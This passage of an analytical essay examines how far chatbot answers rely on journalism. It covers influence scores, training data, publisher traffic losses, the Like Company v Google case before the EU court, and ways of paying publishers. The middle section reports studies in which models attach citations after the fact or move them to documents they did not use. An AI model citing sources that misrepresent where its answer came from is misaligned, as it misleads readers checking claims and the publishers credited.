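Each term runs from 0 to 1. *R* depends on how many times the answer refers to the page, up to three. *E* is higher if the first reference comes early, and *P* is the share of the answer's paragraphs that the page covers. *S* measures similarity of vocabulary, and *W* measures overlap in two- and three-word phrases.

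The data cover 602 questions put to ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity. News made up 31 percent of ChatGPT's citations, 19 percent of Google's and 16 percent of Perplexity's. But news sites had an average influence of 0.073, the lowest of seven types of website. Commercial sites averaged 0.103 and encyclopedias 0.214.

This suggests that chatbots take less of their text from news pages than from encyclopedias, but it doesn't show that news pages matter less. A newspaper gets a low score even if it supplies the one decisive figure, and a long explainer can get a high score for repeating what the model could have written without it. The average for news pages, 0.073, is also strangely low, since a single reference in the text adds 0.067 (0.20 × 1/3) before the other terms are counted. That suggests many of the news pages appeared only in a list of sources, unless the software missed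 references to them in the text.

The score also varies by product. Pages cited by ChatGPT averaged 0.27, more than four times the averages for Google and Perplexity, which gave more links. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which compared AI search systems using 11,000 real queries, also found that they differ in how selectively they use the material they cite. So a study that adds up links from several chatbots may treat very different uses of a page as equal.

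Shapley values, a method from game theory, can divide credit between the two newspapers in the supermarket example. The method adds the pages in every possible order, and a page's contribution is the average amount it improves the answer when added. Each newspaper comes before the other in half of the orders, and whichever comes first adds the fine to the answer. Each newspaper therefore gets half the credit for the fine, and the magazine gets none.

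*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) makes the same general point, that a document's value depends on how much of its information the other documents lack. Calculating this value exactly takes a lot of computation, because ten pages can form 1,024 different sets and each set needs at least one answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) also notes that Shapley methods usually require many repeated trials.

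### Journalism that a link count misses

Some answers draw on journalism in the model's training data. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) examined about 14,000 real conversations with chatbots that could search the web. Gemini fetched no web content for 34 percent of its answers, and GPT-4o fetched none for 24 percent, so those answers had to rely mainly on training data.

Newspapers were fairly late to block AI crawlers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that about 75 percent of top publishers did so at various times from mid-2023, and that some later lifted the block. Blocking a crawler doesn't delete the articles it has already collected, so older reporting may still inform newer models' answers.

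It is very hard to tell how much of a model's answer comes from journalism. A model may have learned the same fact from a newspaper, a court judgment and hundreds of pages that repeated the story, and removing pages from a search can't show how much each one contributed. A direct test would be to train two models, one with newspapers in its training data and one without, and compare their answers. Only a few companies could afford to do this with a large model.

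Journalism also reaches answers through Wikipedia. In the EBU and BBC study, Radio-Canada found that 58 percent of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers were Wikipedia pages. Its English-language counterpart, CBC, pointed out that Wikipedia often draws on public broadcasters and other media, sometimes without clear credit. Both broadcasters belong to a group suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which may explain why ChatGPT relied so heavily on Wikipedia in their tests.

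When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed part of its answer to a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled article in Le Monde. A count of the links in Gemini's answer would miss both sources, and it would have missed Le Monde even if Gemini had linked to the Wikipedia page.

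Journalism could also contribute substantially through other sites that chatbots cite. Encyclopedias and aggregators received 17.4 percent of links in Muck Rack's May edition. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a third of what chatbots took from those pages came from the press, journalism's contribution would rise from 27 to about 33 percent.

### Links that exaggerate journalism's role

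Wallat and colleagues describe systems that write an answer first and then search for pages to support it. Links added this way can help a reader check the answer, but they can't show where the answer came from, so they can make a newspaper seem to have contributed more than it did.

A system that reads the pages first may also match links to sentences superficially. To test this, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from answers by Cohere's Command R+ model. They added each phrase to a document that the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, then asked the same question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it 57 percent of the time. The new answer repeated the phrase in only 63 to 70 percent of cases, so the model cited the altered document for it in closer to 40 percent of all cases.

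Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a small open model and a control in which they added no phrase. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 3 percent on a set based on web pages.

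These rates measure how easily a citation shifts from one source to another, not how many links in ordinary answers lead to pages the model didn't use. The model may well have gotten the actor's name from the Ledger article even if it matched the citation unreliably. Neither test used a current commercial chatbot, and the 3 percent rate for web pages suggests that the problem may be modest in ordinary web search.

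Several links for one fact can also inflate the count. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 addresses but referred to only three of them in its answer. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the Gulf of America, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but didn't use six of them, including articles about first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. Counting all nine would triple the number of links to journalism in that answer.

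Even links that support the answer can repeat one another. Suppose an answer contains two facts. One has a link to a government page, and the other has links to four newspapers that printed the same news agency story. Journalism has 80 percent of the links but supports only half of the facts, and a single agency reporter may have done all the reporting. Other websites also copy from each other, so repetition raises journalism's overall share only if chatbots cite duplicate news stories more often than duplicates of other pages.

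## What publishers receive in visits and payment

In its article, Rzeczpospolita asks who will pay for the news that chatbots use. Publishers had an unwritten bargain with search engines. Google copied their pages into its index and sent them readers, who saw advertisements or bought subscriptions. Links in AI answers can also bring readers, but seem to do so much less often.

Chartbeat, which sells audience measurement software to publishers, found that Google Search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell 40 percent between July 2025 and July 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* that the decline was twice as steep as the year before. If the earlier fall was 20 percent, these publishers got 48 visits from Google in July 2026 for every 100 in July 2024.

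Ziff Davis, the American owner of the technology site CNET and the games site IGN, had a similar result. *Ziff Davis Google Referrals* (Torossian, 2026) reports that the company's Google referrals fell 37 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after falling 23 percent a year earlier. That quarter, Google showed links to the company's pages about 2.7 billion times in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Chief executive Vivek Shah told investors that this was nearly ten times the number of clicks from Google Search.

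Those clicks include clicks on ordinary search results, and Google publishes no separate count for AI links, so the comparison gives only an upper limit on the click rate for AI links. Even if every click from Google had come from an AI link, readers would have clicked on only about one in ten of the links shown, and the true rate must be far lower.

The best direct measurement is from March 2025, when Pew Research Center recorded more than 68,000 Google searches by 900 Americans. Users clicked a link inside the AI summary in 1 percent of the searches that showed one. If a summary has nine links, about the average Semgence found for AI Overviews in Poland, that is one click for every 900 links shown. At that rate, 2.7 billion link displays would bring Ziff Davis three million visits, or around 1 percent of its visits from Google. This estimate is rough because it combines old American data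 with newer Polish data, but the true figure would have to be ten times higher for AI links to matter much to the company's traffic.

A licensing deal doesn't seem to protect a publisher's traffic. The Current, an advertising trade magazine, reports that click-through rates to publishers' sites dropped significantly in 2025 whether or not the publishers had deals with AI companies. AI scraping of news sites, meaning automated copying of their pages, rose 55 percent from the third to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to data the magazine quotes from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI bots for access.

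### How much of the fall comes from AI answers

Chartbeat's 40 percent figure includes Google visits lost for any reason. Changes to Google's rankings can reduce visits to a site, interest in news rises and falls with events, and some people now ask ChatGPT what they used to ask Google.

Pew's data from March 2025 allow a rough estimate of how much AI summaries could reduce clicks. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 percent of searches without a summary and in 8 percent of searches with one. About 18 percent of searches showed a summary. Including clicks on links inside summaries, there were nearly 14 clicks per 100 searches. If Google had shown a summary on every search and users had behaved the same way, clicks would have fallen to 9 per 100, a drop of 35 percent.

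Even in this extreme case, the summaries that Pew studied could hardly explain a 40 percent fall by themselves. Either Google's AI answers now keep more people from clicking than they did in early 2025, or they reduce visits to publishers more than to other websites, or something else contributed, and all three are plausible. Pew's comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a sentence or two can answer, and many of those searches would have ended without a click anyway.

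Google disputes that its AI products are reducing visits to websites. In August 2025, its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google Search to websites had been relatively stable over the previous year. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict Chartbeat's data. Total clicks can stay stable while many shift from newspapers to forums and video sites, and most of the 40 percent fall that Chartbeat measured came after Reid wrote.

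Publishers that lose visits also don't lose income in the same proportion. Ziff Davis's revenue fell by only 5.6 percent, to $289.3 million, because its subscriptions, apps and newsletters don't depend on Google, though its adjusted operating profit fell by 16 percent. A local news site that relies on advertising has much less protection. The industry was in trouble long before AI answers, and publishers can't fairly blame chatbots for newspapers' long decline in advertising income. Majmurek (2026), in *Czy media informacyjne przetrwają rewolucję AI?* ("Will the news media survive the AI revolution?"), puts that decline at 80 percent over two decades.

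### Like Company v Google

The main European court case on these questions began with an article published by Like Company, which runs several free Hungarian news portals and earns money from advertising on them. In July 2023, one of the portals reported that the singer Kozsó still wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, then called Bard and now Gemini, to summarise the article in Hungarian, and it did.

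The publisher Like Company sued Google Ireland in the Budapest Regional Court. It relies on a right that a 2019 EU directive gives to press publishers, separate from the copyright in each article. Under this right, online services need a publisher's permission to copy its press publications or make them available to the public. The right doesn't cover links, individual words or very short extracts.

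In April 2025, the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. They appear in the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), and in plain language they are:

1. Does a chatbot communicate an article to the public when its answer shows text partly identical to the publisher's page, and does it matter that the chatbot only predicts the next word?
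2. Does training a model on articles count as reproducing them?
3. If so, does the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, allow it?
4. If a user's prompt refers to an article and the answer shows some or all of it, has the chatbot's provider reproduced the article?

Like Company argued that the answer proved the chatbot had accessed its article, and that agreeing to appear in a search engine doesn't mean agreeing to anything more. Google replied that the answer contained only some of the article's facts, that the page was already free to read, and that the chatbot had hallucinated, or made up, most of the answer.

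Google seems to be right on that last point. The chatbot described a pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and critics who feared for the dolphins. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of this was in the article. The chatbot also put the pool's volume at 1,000 cubic metres, although a pool of those dimensions would hold 1,875.

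### When an answer takes the place of an article

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, who don't have to follow it.

Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advises the Court to focus on the chatbot's answers. He considers the two questions about training hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles and because training isn't an "online use" of them. He adds that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training, though publishers can opt out. At the hearing in March, a judge had asked Google whether its models might memorise texts. According to Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News, Google's lawyer said that nobody could completely rule this out, but there was no evidence of it in this case.

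The CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release, sets out two considerations for whether a chatbot's answers infringe the publisher's right. The first is how the chatbot got the article, since the copying can infringe if it got around a paywall or an effective block on scraping. The second is what the answer takes from the article. Szpunar would let a chatbot repeat the facts, because the right protects the publisher's investment in the publication, not a monopoly on the news. But the answer can infringe if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

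Three invented answers about a freely available article on the dolphins illustrate Szpunar's test. The first gives only one bare fact, that Kozsó wants to keep dolphins at Lake Balaton, and is lawful. The second gives every fact in the article, in a new order and in new words. The third follows the article paragraph by paragraph and changes only a word here and there. Only the third clearly fails the test, although many readers of the second would have no reason to open the article either.

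The second answer is the important one for publishers. Rzeczpospolita's report on the opinion, *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026), opens with the claim that an AI provider infringes a publisher's rights if the answer becomes a substitute for reading the article. That is too broad, because an answer that replaces the article doesn't infringe if the chatbot has taken only its facts. For a short news story, the facts are usually what the reader wanted. Cases between the second answer and the third will be hard to decide because, as Rijo notes, Szpunar doesn't accept that paraphrasing always makes an answer lawful.

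Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model, or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective measures against the copying. Chatbot answers that systematically reproduced articles' form of expression in this way would generally also infringe the separate right to make the articles available to the public.

The opinion was mixed for Google, although Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) presented it as a defeat. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open have agreed to let chatbots use them. But he also found that the dolphin answer doesn't appear to meet the test for infringement, and that Google seems to have taken suitable measures. Like Company could therefore help establish a right for publishers and still lose its own case.

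The judges were still deliberating at the start of December 2026. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, has urged them to be cautious in this case. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita expects a judgment in 2027. The Budapest court will then decide the dispute in line with that judgment, which will also bind courts in other EU countries that face the same problem.

### The dispute in Poland

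Polish publishers want the large technology companies to pay for the press material they use. Duszczyk connects the dispute to "zero-click searches", in which someone reads the answer on the results page and never visits a website. A newspaper gets no advertising income from such a search, even if the answer came from its article and links to it.

Poland added the EU press publishers' right to its copyright law in 2024. If a publisher and a technology company can't agree on a fee, they can turn to the telecommunications regulator, UKE, for mediation and, if that fails, a decision. In the CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025), a case involving Meta, Szpunar concluded that EU law allows countries to take measures to make publishers' rights effective as long as the measures don't undermine freedom of contract. A duty to negotiate fits that condition more easily than a fee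 imposed by a regulator.

The dispute over AI answers was still unsettled in November 2026. Natalia Lener-Bobek, a Polish technology lawyer, told Rzeczpospolita that chatbot companies will probably have to sign licences with publishers because they need fresh news. She considers Szpunar's opinion a victory for AI companies on training and for publishers on commercial use.

Her prediction may be too optimistic. If the Court follows Szpunar, a Polish newspaper with freely available articles would have a claim only against answers that closely follow its wording. It would first have to find those answers, which appear on other people's screens and may differ each time. A newspaper with a paywall would be in a stronger position because it could also object to a chatbot that bypassed it.

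### The arguments over payment

Publishers complain that AI companies take their articles without permission or payment, and that the resulting answers compete with those articles for readers. Szpunar summarises both complaints at the start of his opinion. Technology companies and other critics contest them.

One argument is that publishers have always benefited from free links. Public Knowledge, an American group that campaigns for an open internet, points out in *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* that news publishers relied on users and platforms to share their work, which brought them clicks and advertising revenue. This was a good argument when search results mainly directed people to publishers' pages, but it is much weaker if only one AI summary in a hundred brings a click. Szpunar suggests that chatbot answers may complement the press instead of replacing it, but the traffic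 figures so far give little support for this.

The argument that nobody owns facts is stronger. If the first newspaper to report a fine could charge everyone who mentioned it, other newspapers would have to pay too, and journalists depend heavily on each other's reporting. Publishers can answer that finding the facts is often the expensive part, since an investigation may take a year and a chatbot can restate its findings in seconds. That is a reason for a new subsidy or a new right, but it doesn't show that AI companies are breaking the existing rules. A new right broad enough to cover facts would also restrict reporters, historians and anyone else who writes about the news.

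AI companies also say that publishers can block their crawlers. Szpunar doesn't treat a failure to block as consent, because Google uses the same bots for search and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may rank lower in search results. Yet he writes that his approach leaves publishers in a "strong bargaining position", since chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news.

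Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, argues that these two views don't fit together. A side is strong in a negotiation if it would lose little by walking away and the other side would lose a lot. A publisher that withdraws from Google may lose most of its readers, whereas Google can use another newspaper's article on the same event. Schrepel counts 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. He notes that five competition authorities have examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020, and that Szpunar cites none of them.

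Schrepel's objection is convincing for Google but less so for OpenAI, which runs no search engine that newspapers depend on, so a newspaper loses little by blocking it. Competition from other newspapers weakens the newspaper's position with OpenAI, since ChatGPT can often find the same story elsewhere, unless the newspaper has information that nobody else has. Ezra Eeman of the publishers' association WAN-IFRA makes a similar point about small outlets, which may appear in AI answers when few other sources cover a local subject.

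Regulators could require Google to let publishers opt out of its AI answers while staying in its search results. That would remove the penalty for blocking, but newspapers would still compete with each other. Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* discusses a licence fee paid by Google as an alternative, but also describes its problems. Publishers could come to depend on Google for funding, earlier attempts failed because Google had more bargaining power, and a fee wouldn't bring readers back.

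In a white paper, ICLE, an American law and economics centre, opposes using competition law in disputes over payment to publishers. It argues that competition law can't guarantee payment whenever an AI summary reduces a publisher's traffic, and that it offers little basis for action against a small AI company without a dominant position. ICLE considers these disputes mainly a matter for copyright and licensing. This seems right about the limits of competition law, but it is a weaker answer to complaints about Google, whose dominance in search makes blocking it damaging for publishers.

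The broadest argument for payment is that AI companies depend on a continuing supply of human work. An essay published by Brookings, an American think tank, argues that if AI destroys the income that pays for good reporting, AI answers will get worse too. It also warns publishers against measuring the value of news only by referrals, as they did with search engines and social media. But even if AI companies collectively need journalism, each has reason to let the others pay for it. Losing one newspaper would barely affect any particular chatbot.

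This gives publishers a reason to negotiate together. The Reuters Institute describes several attempts, from international coalitions that set technical standards to national bargaining organisations. Szpunar acknowledges that negotiating a separate licence with every publisher would be costly, and that a general tariff may sometimes work better. A tariff would need a rule for dividing the money among publishers.

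### Paying publishers by their links

Citation counts are an obvious candidate for that rule, and publishers could already use them in negotiations. Eeman imagines a publisher telling an AI company: "We are in 80% of answers. We're always there. You need us."

Eeman's example uses a response share, which can give a very different result from a share of links. Suppose a €1 million fund pays Polish newspapers for their use in ChatGPT and Gemini. The answers and press links below come from the earlier Polish example, which combined Semgence's link counts with the press shares in Rzeczpospolita. For the last row, assume that no ChatGPT answer has more than one press link and every Gemini answer has at least one.

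| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 90 | 10 |
| Press links | 15 | 22 |
| Paid to newspapers, by links | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| Answers with a press link | 15 | 10 |
| Paid to newspapers, by answers with a press link | €600,000 | €400,000 |

If the fund counts links, newspapers that Gemini cites get 60 percent of the money, although Gemini gave only a tenth of the answers. They would get this much because Gemini shows more links per answer, not because they did more reporting or reached more readers. If Google redesigned Gemini to show half as many links, their share would fall from €600,000 to about €430,000, and the difference would go to newspapers that ChatGPT cites. Counting answers instead would remove this effect and give most of the money to newspapers that ChatGPT cites, but it would still leave out every answer that uses a newspaper's work without a link.

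The effect would be worse if each AI company had to pay a fixed amount per press link. A company could cut its bill by hiding sources, and the company that linked to newspapers most often would pay the most. Payments would also change whenever a chatbot changed how often it linked to the press. By Searchable's count, editorial sites' income from ChatGPT under such a fee would have fallen by about a third within days in August 2026.

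Journalism's share of citations is also a poor basis for deciding how large the fund should be. If AI companies set aside €10 million for all their sources and gave the press its share, the press would receive €1.4 million using BuzzStream's figure of 14 percent and nearly €3.8 million using Meltwater's 37.6 percent. Most of the negotiation would then be about what counts as journalism, including whether pages comparing credit cards do.

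Links also don't match what the law protects. An answer can link to an article but take only facts from it, and Szpunar's test would require no payment for that. If Gemini had attached a link to its answer about the dolphins, Like Company would have earned the full rate for an answer that was mostly invented. An answer that closely copied an article without linking to it would earn the article's publisher nothing.

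With a charge for each page a chatbot fetches, payment would depend less on how many links the chatbot displays, and publishers can check their server records to see which bots have visited. But ChatGPT rarely opens the pages its searches return. It usually works from short extracts, so the charge would have to cover those, and only the AI companies and their search suppliers know how often chatbots use them.
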